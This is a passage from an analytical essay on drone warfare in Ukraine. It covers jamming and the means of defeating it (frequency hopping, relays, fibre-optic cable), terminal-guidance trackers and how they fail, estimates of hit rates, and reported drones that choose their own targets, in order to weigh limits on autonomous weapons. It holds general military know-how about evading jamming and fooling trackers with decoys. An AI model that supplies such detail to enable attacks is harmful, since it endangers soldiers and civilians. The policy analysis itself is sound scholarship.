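The number is also out of date. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, while more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. At 375,000 drones a month, losses of 10,000 a month would be less than 3% of production.

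A scout drone that fails to return is a loss, but an FPV drone explodes when it succeeds, so an army loses nearly every one it launches. The share of flights that achieve their purpose is therefore a more useful figure than the number of drones lost. Zabrodskyi et al. estimated that only about a third of Ukrainian drone missions succeeded in the early months of the war. Electronic warfare was a common cause of failure, but missions also failed because crews found no target at the expected place or because the Russians hit their ground station. The estimate is mainly about reconnaissance, so it is not a reliable guide to FPV attacks in 2026.

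In his later work for RUSI, Watling writes that jamming can "effectively deny a part of the battlespace" to FPV drones flown by radio, though bad weather and physical protection stop them too. Autonomy could therefore prevent only some failed attacks, because software that steers without a radio link doesn't get a drone through fog or netting.

A wasted flight still matters to units at the front. OSW (2025), a research centre in Warsaw, reported an estimate that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed around 2,500. A brigade this short of drones has a strong reason to want any remedy that gets more of them to their targets.

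### Ways to keep the radio link

The cheapest remedy is to change frequency. A drone that hops between channels in step with its ground station can force the enemy to jam all of them at once. A jammer has limited power, so the more channels it covers, the less power it can put into each. If the 10-watt jammer in the earlier example had to cover 50 channels, each would receive only 0.2 watts, and the jammer's advantage at 500 metres would fall from 2,560 to about 51. A developer in Kyiv showed Ling a chip that hopped up to 25 times a second and cost hundreds of dollars with its antennas. Antennas that tune out jamming can cost more than $30,000 each, which is far too much for a drone that flies once.

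Moving to a frequency that the enemy isn't jamming works even better, until the enemy notices. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes a Russian attack near Pokrovsk in 2024. Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators and sent them against a weaker unit, using drones on a frequency that Ukrainian jammers didn't cover. Several villages fell before the Ukrainians adapted.

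Such advantages are temporary. RUSI's *Mass Precision Strike* estimates that drones need updates to their software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to remain effective. These updates are expensive, but autonomy wouldn't end the need for them, because the enemy would still change its camouflage and decoys.

A second remedy is a relay, usually another drone that flies high behind the attack drone and passes signals between it and the pilot. In the worked example, a 1-watt relay 2 km from the attack drone would reduce the jammer's advantage from 2,560 to 160. The relay's height also lets its signal clear trees and hills that would block the pilot's direct signal during a dive.

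Russia has used relays with the Lancet, a drone that circles before diving at its target. Earlier versions had a range of up to 40 km. According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, a Z-16 reconnaissance drone, which can fly for four hours, finds a target and keeps it in view until the Lancet arrives. The Z-16 also relays the Lancet's signal, and its operator watches the strike and orders another if the first fails. A person can therefore choose targets tens of kilometres away without relying on one long radio link. But the enemy can shoot down the relay drone, and Watling warns that forces must expect to lose reconnaissance drones steadily.

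Satellite communications can extend a link even further. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French research institute Ifri, find that commercial satellite services now support Ukraine's day-to-day drone operations. They also warn that Ukraine depends heavily on a single provider, that the enemy can interfere with the signals, and that a provider can restrict service by location.

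Finally, an army can attack the jammers. A jammer is easy to locate while it transmits, and Ling describes a suitcase-sized Ukrainian detector that finds Russian jammers for the artillery. Forcing a jammer to retreat also helps, because at 2 km from the drone it has only one-sixteenth of the effect it had at 500 metres.

Rubicon, a Russian military drone organisation set up to develop new tactics, hunts Ukrainian jammers along with radars, communications equipment and drone crews. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that once Ukraine has to move its electronic warfare equipment back from the front, it finds it harder to detect and jam Russian drones. Ukrainian units also look for jammers when they prepare an assault. Dug-in positions often survive the small charges that drones carry, so Watling recommends laser-guided artillery shells, which jamming doesn't affect. But an attacker can hardly destroy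 every small jammer when each platoon has one, so destroying jammers works best on a short stretch of front and for a limited time.

### Fibre-optic cable

A drone controlled through fibre-optic cable needs no radio link. It carries a reel of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it, and pulses of light in the fibre carry commands to the drone and video back to the pilot. Radio noise does not affect the light. The pilot also keeps a clear picture when the drone drops behind a wall or a hill, and can steer it until it hits.

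A fibre-optic drone is also harder to detect because it doesn't transmit video by radio. Watling notes that soldiers intercept video from enemy drones to learn what the pilots are targeting. They can't intercept video that travels as light through a cable.

Armies have steered missiles by wire for decades, but Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones widely in this war. According to the Institute for the Study of War, these drones gave Russian forces an advantage from mid-2024 because they resisted jamming, could hit armoured vehicles precisely and were simple enough to make in large numbers. Russian developers were also working on machine vision, which lets a drone recognise and follow a target, and the institute thinks they probably turned to fibre to avoid waiting for it.

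Ukraine was slower than Russia to adopt fibre-optic drones. A Ukrainian company commander said his country's forces were concentrating on fielding them, but in June 2025 the government was still trying to catch up with Russian production. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* attributes Russia's lead to greater resources and centralised production, which let it expand quickly once it has found something that works. ThePrint's *From Turkey-made Bayraktars to fibre-optic FPVs* (2026) describes how Ukrainian units have since used fibre-optic drones in heavily jammed sectors such as the one near Chasiv Yar.

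The cable's most obvious drawback is its weight. Ordinary telecommunications fibre, about a quarter of a millimetre thick with its coating, weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 10 km weighs about 0.7 kg and 20 km about 1.4 kg, without the reel. A small quadcopter that carries this must carry less explosive or make a shorter flight. A bigger quadcopter can carry more, but it costs more and is easier to shoot down.

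The fibre can also snag on branches, fences and power lines, or break if something pulls on it. If it breaks, the pilot loses control of the drone. Pilots therefore have to plan a route that won't drag the fibre across obstacles, and they can't double back as freely as they could with a radio link.

The length of the cable also limits how far the pilot can stay from the fighting. Ling mentions a German drone, the HIGHCAT, whose cable is 6 miles (nearly 10 km) long. With that cable, a pilot 6 km behind the front line could reach less than 4 km beyond it. This limit matters more as both armies get better at finding pilots. Watling reports that the danger has pushed pilots further back, and that most FPV kills now happen within 3 km either side of the forward Ukrainian positions. He adds that FPV pilots have to stay in one place while they fly, and that the enemy can also find and strike those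 who use fibre.

Watling, whose fieldwork ran to August 2025, calls electronic warfare "an integral part of all operations" and describes jamming of control frequencies as vital to the survival of moving troops. Neither army would have put this effort into jamming if its enemy had stopped flying drones by radio. Kostiuk and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that fibre made the electronic warfare race between Russia and Ukraine "obsolete" in 2024. Elsewhere in their study, they claim more modestly that fibre-optic and autonomous drones have made jamming less effective, so that defenders increasingly have to shoot drones down.

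Fibre-optic drones, which are immune to radio jamming, can also destroy jammers so that cheaper radio drones can fly in the area they covered. An army can therefore benefit from fibre without fitting it to every drone. Watling lists fibre-optic FPV drones among the weapons that Russian forces use against Ukrainian jammers, radars, command posts and pilots.

### Did jamming make autonomy unavoidable?

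The Institute for the Study of War found that both sides had difficulty with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. Their first large-scale answer to jammed radio links therefore kept the pilot in control until impact. Euromaidan Press points out that a drone that needed no operator could also ignore jamming, without trailing a cable.

One experienced Ukrainian drone commander told Watling in August 2025 that his pilots would never use "pixel lock", a form of terminal guidance, if they could keep their video, because it made their attacks much less effective against most targets. Better software could change their minds, but his account suggests that crews with a working link had little wish to give up control.

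The case for autonomy is stronger at longer range. No practical cable reaches a target 100 km away, and the enemy can attack relays and satellite links. At that range, an army that insists on human control may have to choose its targets before launch, which works for an oil refinery but not for a moving truck. The case for autonomy is also stronger where jamming cuts the link early and fibre is impractical because the ground is too wooded or the pilot is too far back.

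In the earlier example, two armies each launch 100 drones a day and lose contact with 30. If the army that kept the limit could use fibre or relays to complete 20 of those 30 attacks, its disadvantage would fall from 30 attacks a day to 10. In exchange, it would have to use smaller charges and extra relay drones, and its pilots would have to work closer to the front. The proportion of attacks saved will vary by sector, but counting every jammed drone as a loss caused by human control overstates the disadvantage.

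Both armies still have reasons to replace the pilot. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a report that Rubicon destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. Fibre protects the link but leaves crews like these exposed to attack, so an army that wants autonomy to save its pilots would want it even without jamming.

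## How terminal guidance works and what it changed in Ukraine

Fibre-optic cables and relays keep the pilot connected until the drone hits. Terminal guidance lets a drone that has lost its connection keep flying toward a target the pilot has already chosen. If it works as well as its makers claim, an army could obey a rule that a person must choose every target and still overcome much of the jamming.

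### From the pilot's mark to the strike

CSIS describes an attack with VGI-9, which drone manufacturers called one of the most widely used targeting systems in Ukraine. Before the flight, the pilot enters a PIN, which prevents the enemy from using the targeting function if they capture the drone. The pilot flies to the area manually, looks for a target on the live video, confirms it by eye and locks onto it. Software then steers the drone into the marked point. While the radio link lasts, the pilot can adjust the drone's course with one stick, for instance towards a tank's thinnest armour. If the link drops, the attack continues without the pilot's corrections.

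The Fourth Law demonstrated its module to CSIS using video of a moving truck. The pilot flipped one switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One program then tracked the truck's image and another flew the drone, while a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) kept redrawing the truck's outline.

The simplest version of this tracking stores the small patch of picture inside the square. The camera takes many pictures a second, so the target barely moves from one to the next. The software searches near the old position for the best match to the patch and moves the square there. It also updates the stored patch, because the truck looks larger as the drone approaches and may turn. If the square drifts to the left, the drone turns left. All of this happens on board, so jamming the radio doesn't interrupt it.

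Terminal guidance software can track a target without recognising what it is. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot can click on a soldier, a bunker or an S-300 air-defence system, and most of the software is fairly simple. Such a tracker cannot begin an attack until someone selects a target. Other products recognise objects. ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, labels infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, and CSIS reports that it can detect and lock on to them from 1 km away. In Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), from October 2026, one speaker praises AI that puts a frame around a target from a kilometre away, even when the person watching may not see it.

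The drone has to lock onto its target before jamming cuts the video. CSIS reports that the portable jammers Russia places around valuable equipment cover a radius of roughly 200–300 metres. A drone that locks on at 500 metres is still outside their range, and at 100 km/h it needs about 18 seconds to reach the target. Stronger jammers reach further. In the worked example of the 10-watt jammer, a link that could tolerate noise 1,000 times stronger than the signal failed about 800 metres from the target, so a lock at 500 metres would have come too late.

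VGI-9 has a separate function for jamming on the way to the target. When interference appears, the pilot levels the drone and switches on "cruise control", which holds its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The pilot can then look for a target as usual. This helps against the front-line jammers that break the link soon after launch, but only if the link returns once the drone is past them.

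A longer lock-on distance also increases the delay between the pilot's decision and the strike, from 18 seconds at 500 metres to more than a minute at 2 km. If the link has gone, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The pilot also has to judge the target from a smaller image. Requiring a person to choose the target doesn't solve either problem.

### What makes it fail

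Software can follow only what the camera shows. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 720 pixels wide, the picture spans 1,000 metres of ground at a distance of 500 metres. Each pixel then covers about 1.4 metres, so a tank 7 metres long takes up five pixels. At 100 metres the same tank takes up 25. A person half a metre wide fills less than one pixel at 500 metres and about two at 100. A sharper camera or a narrower lens puts more pixels on the target, but a narrower lens shows the pilot less of the surroundings.

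Crews at the front ran into these limits. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and in May 2025 still called it "raw". He said it worked normally on fixed-wing drones but was mediocre on tactical ones. FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, the drones had trouble homing in on moving ones, and crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use machine vision at all.

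Smoke, fog or a tree can hide a target long enough for the software to lose it. The software can also drift onto the wrong object as it updates its stored image patch. As a vehicle passes behind a bush, the patch may take in more bush and less vehicle, until the tracking square stays on the bush while the vehicle drives away. A similar error could explain footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

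Decoys are a problem when the target is being chosen. Once the pilot has marked an inflatable tank, a plain tracker will follow it as readily as a real one. With recognition software, the decoy may have to fool the software too. CSIS credits AI with spotting decoys that deceive the human eye, but elsewhere lists decoys among the main obstacles for recognition algorithms. Either claim can be true until one side adapts.

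A drone that tracks its target successfully may still hit the wrong part of it. Ukrainian operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its most vulnerable part. This may be why the commander who spoke to Watling had no use for pixel lock while his pilots still had video.

### Navigating by pictures of the ground

Image-based navigation, which journalists often also describe as AI guidance, solves a different problem from terminal guidance. It lets a drone work out its own position without a satellite signal. The onboard computer compares the camera's view of the ground with stored satellite and terrain data. American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched scenes this way in the 1980s, according to a November 2026 study of Russian long-range weapons by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research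 group.

A drone can also estimate how far it has moved by comparing successive pictures of the ground. This needs no stored map, but small errors add up over a long flight, and the ground has to show enough detail. Skydio, an American company that supplies reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, could at first use the method only below 30 metres, where the cameras saw enough features. It later raised the limit to 300 metres.

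Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border. CSIS describes routes with more than 1,000 waypoints, planned to avoid air defences. Planners choose the refinery or airfield before launch, so a person has selected the target even if the drone flies most of the way without contact. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries, still relied mainly on an operator for the final approach when CSIS studied it. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the operator stays connected at such distances.

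### Ukrainian modules

The best-documented Ukrainian system is The Fourth Law's TFL-1, a camera and small computer that fit on common FPV drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025) reports that the module takes over for the last 500 metres and adds 10–20% to the cost of a drone. CSIS puts its cost at $50–100 and the Kyiv Independent at roughly $70.

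Several drones now carry the module. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* lists the Vyriy-10 with TFL-1 at 18,500 hryvnias (around $450). The Fourth Law's own Lupynis-10 can carry 1 kg to a target 30 km away, or up to 3.5 kg over shorter distances, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology outlet. Razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* reports that a version with a thermal camera for night attacks costs 48,000 hryvnias on the state-run Brave1 Market. In July 2026 the manufacturer TAF Industries added a drone with the module to the official catalogue, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* ("Ukrainian FPV drone with AI has learned to attack even after losing contact").

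Ruslan Shevchuk, who commands Ukraine's 58th Brigade, told dev.ua that his pilots had used TFL-1 since March 2025 and that it works, though he said its advantages are clearest in special missions.

NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, sells comparable software called Underdog. Foreign suppliers compete with both. In July 2026, *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) reported a €90 million purchase of drones from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, with targeting software from the American company Auterion. Germany confirmed the financing two days later, according to Chiu's *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*. The deal works out at €1,800 a drone, more than four times the price of the Vyriy-10 with TFL-1, so "an AI drone" can mean products with very different equipment.

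### The Lancet and later Russian drones

Russia was the first to use machine vision in combat. According to the Institute for the Study of War, it introduced the technology on the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, promised a Ukrainian equivalent in February 2024, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision the next month.

The Lancet's automatic target lock reportedly malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024, and Western experts questioned how automated it was and whether it could recognise objects reliably. Footage showed the drone hitting some artillery and rocket launchers but not going after camouflaged targets. It was still dangerous because its operator could watch and steer it through a relay.

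Russian developers tested a cheaper successor, the light attack drone Tyuvik, in June 2024 and announced series production in May 2025. They say an operator chooses the target and the drone completes the strike without satellite navigation or a link to the pilot, a division of labour like the Ukrainian one. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a Russian drone with a range of up to 80 km that reportedly selects targets itself, which goes beyond terminal guidance.

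According to the Molfar study, by late 2026 Russia was using drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with an operator. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces 705 AI-relevant components that investigators recovered from Russian unmanned systems. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for more than half of the components and about 57% of the processors. Scharre and Lamberth suggested controlling chips as one way to enforce a limit on military AI. These components reached Russian weapons despite years of sanctions, so controls would have to work much better than they have so far.

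### How much more often do the drones hit?

The most widely used estimate, from CSIS, is that autonomous navigation, in which CSIS includes terminal guidance, raises a strike's success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS also reports that crews can often achieve with one or two drones what used to take eight or nine.

The two claims are consistent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a crew needs on average 1/*p* drones for each hit. That is about 7 drones at 15% and about 1.3 at 75%. Eight or nine drones per hit would mean a success rate of 11–13%. A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit needs more drones than the average, as the last column shows.

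| Success rate per drone | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 7 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2 |

In practice the drones' chances of success aren't independent. If a jammer or a net stops the first one, it will probably stop the next one too, so the numbers for low success rates are likely too optimistic.

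CSIS's figures come from interviews with people who had reasons to be optimistic. Manufacturers want to sell their products, and soldiers who asked for a new weapon may want to show that it works. The figures could be too high even if everyone answered honestly. A unit may save its guided drones for good weather, valuable targets and its best pilots, or remember the attacks in which the lock worked and leave out the drones that never got that far. "Success" may also mean different things in the two figures, since a drone can hit a tank but miss the engine the pilot was aiming at.

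The size of the improvement also depends on the starting success rate. Operators interviewed by CSIS put the success rate at 10–15% for most FPV missions but 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. Going from 40% to 75% would cut the number of drones needed per hit by about half, which is a large gain but much smaller than the drop from about seven to 1.3 when the rate starts at 15%. The study also summarises the improvement as "three to four times", although a rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold.

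Terminal guidance alone also seems unlikely to bring the overall hit rate to 70–80% under heavy jamming. If 30 of every 100 drones lose contact before the pilot has found a target, terminal guidance can produce at most 70 hits, even if it never misses. Some drones will also break down or run into nets. So either the interviewees were describing flights with less early jamming, or they counted only drones that reached the target area, or other functions such as cruise control also raised the rate.

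The Fourth Law's current claim is lower. *The Fourth Law та Odd Systems об'єдналися в єдину компанію* ("The Fourth Law and Odd Systems have merged into a single company"), published by Компьютерное Обозрение on 3 December 2026, reports that TFL-1 multiplies the hit rate on operator-chosen targets under jamming by two to four, for 10% more money. A hit rate of 15% would therefore rise to 30–60%. A fourfold gain is possible only if the starting rate is 25% or less, so it cannot apply to skilled pilots with a good link.

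According to RBC-Ukraine, a sceptical frontline unit tried a first batch of TFL-1 modules, and all of the first ten launches hit their targets, some of them in places where terrain blocked the radio signal. The unit then ordered 30 more. Ten hits in ten launches is good evidence that the success rate with the module is above 15%. It doesn't show that the module always works, because a drone with a true success rate of 75% would get ten hits in a row about 6% of the time, and early misses would have been less likely to make the news. A stronger test would fit the module to every drone, switch it on for a random half of the flights and count every launch, including those that failed early.

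An army can buy terminal guidance before these numbers are settled, because it would be worth having even if the true effect were a small fraction of what CSIS reports. A module that adds 10% to the price of a drone pays for itself if it raises the success rate by a tenth, say from 15% to 16.5%. If it added 20%, the success rate would have to reach 18%. A crew with clear video can leave the function off and fly by hand.

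Terminal guidance also shortens training. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes far longer to master.

### How many drones have it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of that year's total of nearly 2 million drones. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI or machine-learning drones at scale.

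Use then grew quickly, at least in Ukraine. Trench Art, a publication about the war, dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on medium-range fixed-wing drones. This fits the institute's finding if most of the growth came in the second half of 2025. The Kyiv Independent calls AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly in the form of terminal guidance. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against enemy targets and over 200 companies making drones with AI.

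However, counts of systems and companies don't show what share of drones have terminal guidance. The ministry aims to equip all frontline drones with computer vision and AI, so it evidently had some way to go. *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market*, published in March 2026 by KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, still listed terminal guidance among the technologies to prioritise and described AI in the sector as mainly human-in-the-loop.

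The known orders are small compared with total production. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The 50,000 that Germany paid for would be 0.5% of that, the same share as the AI order of 2024. The Fourth Law's merged company puts its products on "hundreds of thousands" of combat drones, but that total covers more than one year and includes drones that carry only its cameras. Even 500,000 drones would be only 5% of one year's output.

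Fibre-optic drones give another bound on the share of drones that have terminal guidance. They made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using by September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). A drone controlled through a cable has little need for terminal guidance against jamming, so unless the Guard fits modules to these drones anyway, at most 30% of its fleet can have it. This is an upper limit for the Guard alone, and other branches may differ.

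So the share in late 2026 was probably well above the 0.5% of 2024 and well below the ministry's 100%. The evidence doesn't narrow it much further. "Standard issue" could be accurate for the units that reporters visit without being true of the average drone.

### What it would cost to forbid terminal guidance

If a treaty required a person to stay in control until impact, an army that launched 100 drones a day would score about 15 hits, based on CSIS's figures, while an enemy who ignored the treaty would score about 75. To match that, the first army would have to launch 500 drones a day. Using the lower end of The Fourth Law's claim, the enemy would score 30 hits and the first army would need 200 drones. The rule might not lower the hit rate of skilled pilots with clear video.

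The National Guard's experience suggests that an army could recover much of the difference with fibre-optic cables, but fibre can run short. Azhnyuk, who sells the alternative, told Resilience Media that a supply crisis was pushing manufacturers and units towards autonomous drones, which he called cheaper and longer-ranged. He has a point about range, since a drone would need about 2 kg of ordinary fibre to match the Lupynis-10's 30 km range.

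A ban on terminal guidance would therefore be unlikely to survive a major war, because it would forbid something that costs $50–100, helps most where the fighting is hardest, and leaves the choice of target with a person. A limit could also ban terminal guidance by accident, depending on its wording. UNITED24 Media describes Ukrainian rules under which a person must verify the target in the final stages of an interception. If "final stages" meant the last seconds, no drone could lawfully finish an attack after losing its link. Ukraine buys drones designed to do that, so in practice it seems to accept the pilot's earlier choice as enough.

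A limit that only forbids machines from selecting targets avoids most of these losses, except where jamming cuts the video before the pilot has marked a target. Cruise control can save some of those attacks if the jammed area is narrow. If the jamming extends to the target, only a drone that finds and chooses its own target can complete the attack.

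## From following a chosen target to choosing one

Both armies have now tried drones that choose a target with no pilot connected. The best-reported cases are a Ukrainian test in 2024, a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and Ukrainian strikes in Crimea. Claims in older articles that no such weapon existed are therefore out of date. These cases don't show that either army routinely uses such drones, and it is debatable how much the drone chose in the Zaporizhzhia strike.

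### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, disclosed the 2024 test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported his account on 10 June. Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" that set them to destroy anything they found in a given area. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of that year.

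After launch, nobody could see the drones' video or call them back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays that crews then flew piloted drones over the area to look for results, and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The whole story comes from one man who sells drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Follow-up flights found dead soldiers and a wrecked truck near Chasiv Yar in 2024, but this is weak evidence because artillery and piloted drones were hitting the same area and could have caused the losses. Still, the claimed success was small, and someone inventing one would probably have made it bigger.

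Even if the account is accurate, the ten drones scored at most three hits, and fewer if the soldiers died together or in the truck. Three hits in ten is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. That range includes CSIS's estimate for hand-flown drones, so we can't tell from the test whether the software was better or worse than a pilot. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown the military advantage of keeping people in the loop. That would explain why the test wasn't repeated, but so would a ban, a shortage of money or a decision to spend more time developing the software.

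Kokhanovskyy also said that "everything it sees will be killed". The drones therefore didn't have to tell a Russian soldier from anyone else, which is the hardest part of choosing a target. Such a weapon can be used only where everyone is an enemy. Several hundred civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar itself in the spring of 2024.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, relays the findings of the Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others.

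Their evidence has several parts, which support different conclusions:

- **No radio.** The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. It doesn't show who chose the target, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no antenna either.
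- **A computer.** Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. But the same module can also handle navigation, and Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).
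- **Stored pictures of the ground.** These served for image-based navigation and explain how the drone reached the city.
- **Readable code.** The Russians had not encrypted the module. Officials say the code listed the kinds of object that the drone had learned to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

Only the code bears directly on target selection, and readers have to take Ukrainian officials' word for what it shows. Meduza also points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people. The officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones that had not exploded, and the reporters photographed the modules inside those. Outsiders can therefore be confident that Russia was flying Molniyas with these computers over Zaporizhzhia, but a little less confident about what the drone that killed the three people did.

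If the officials are right about the code, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and its software then looked for something there to hit, most likely the propane tanks. If the petrol station was the target, people chose it and the drone picked only the point of impact, much as terminal guidance might aim for a tank's engine. If each propane tank or pump was a separate target, the drone chose which one to attack. The American directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon could support either reading. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, spoke of living in a "Terminator" film within a few years, while Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

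The drone also missed its target. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, so the victims died at a spot that neither the operators nor, apparently, the software had chosen. A rule that a person must choose every target would probably not have saved them, because people in the Russian army had already chosen a petrol station in a city. Local officials say Russia has aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, but the drone might then have reached the propane. The existing duty not to attack civilian objects fits this case much better than a new rule about autonomy.

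Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) goes further and calls these the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, which overlooks landmines. Earlier claims had less evidence behind them. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a drone that found its own targets and had attacked groups of people, including at markets. In the same year, Tom's Hardware reported a Ukrainian general's claim that a Russian drone called the MS001 could identify targets by itself.

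It is also unclear whether Russia was still testing the drones in Zaporizhzhia or already using them in a campaign. Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing them there since May. Three days before the deaths, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was already mass-deploying the autonomous Molniya, and warned that conventional detection systems might not give early warning of the drones. Many of those systems work by detecting radio signals, so a drone that emits none is useful to an attacker even where nobody is jamming.

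### Crimea, and reports since September

A few weeks after losing his job as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed that Ukraine had tested a new drone in strikes on occupied Crimea (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot, and was not in mass production. Fedorov gave no dates, numbers or types of target, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from the tests.

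Crimea is the more credible of the two Ukrainian cases. Fedorov is an enthusiast for robotic warfare and named the makers of this weapon among the companies he might like to work for, but he had run the ministry for six months, so he was far better placed than Kokhanovskyy to know what the armed forces had done. His admission was also awkward for a government that officially doesn't field such weapons. Crimea is also a likely place for such a test, because most of the peninsula is out of reach of a fibre-optic cable.

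Reports from the autumn of 2026 also suggest a move toward drones that choose their own targets, but most don't make clear whether a person or the software makes the choice. LB.ua noted in October that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade had described using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software picks out a particular target, locks on and completes the attack. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone finds and attacks targets on its own, or only that it finishes an attack after the link has failed.

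The most recent Russian case has the same problem. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. These reports don't establish that the drones used against Kyiv selected their own targets. The brief also cites analysts who think Russia has been sending jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

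President Zelensky warned in October that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as the following year, according to NPR. In late 2026, therefore, both armies probably still used machine target selection only in trials and special operations, and used terminal guidance far more often.

### How short is the step?

A drone that can only track a marked patch of the image can't choose its own target. It would also need software that recognises types of object, a way to reach and search an area without a pilot, and a rule for deciding which objects to attack. Ukrainian modules can already recognise tanks and trucks from a kilometre away, and image-based navigation can guide a drone for much of the journey. The rule can be very simple, such as "attack the first object that the software is 80% sure is a truck".

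Terminal guidance also produces training data for software that chooses its own targets. A pilot who locks on to a truck has, in effect, labelled a picture of a truck. If the unit keeps the video, a developer can use thousands of such pictures to teach software to find trucks by itself. Crews who insist on choosing every target may therefore still be helping to build software that could replace them. Ukraine shares combat footage with its industry for such training. According to a June 2026 post reproduced by Tom's Hardware, more than 100 companies can train software on footage of enemy drones from Brave1, the state defence-technology programme.

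However, militaries can also develop machine target selection without terminal guidance. The Molniya over Zaporizhzhia worked more like a small cruise missile that searches for a target when it arrives. Russia could have built it by adding recognition software to a drone that flies a stored route, even if a treaty had forbidden pilots to hand over control for the last 500 metres. A ban on terminal guidance would therefore require militaries to give up a lot and still wouldn't reliably prevent machine target selection.

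### Which pressures need a machine to choose

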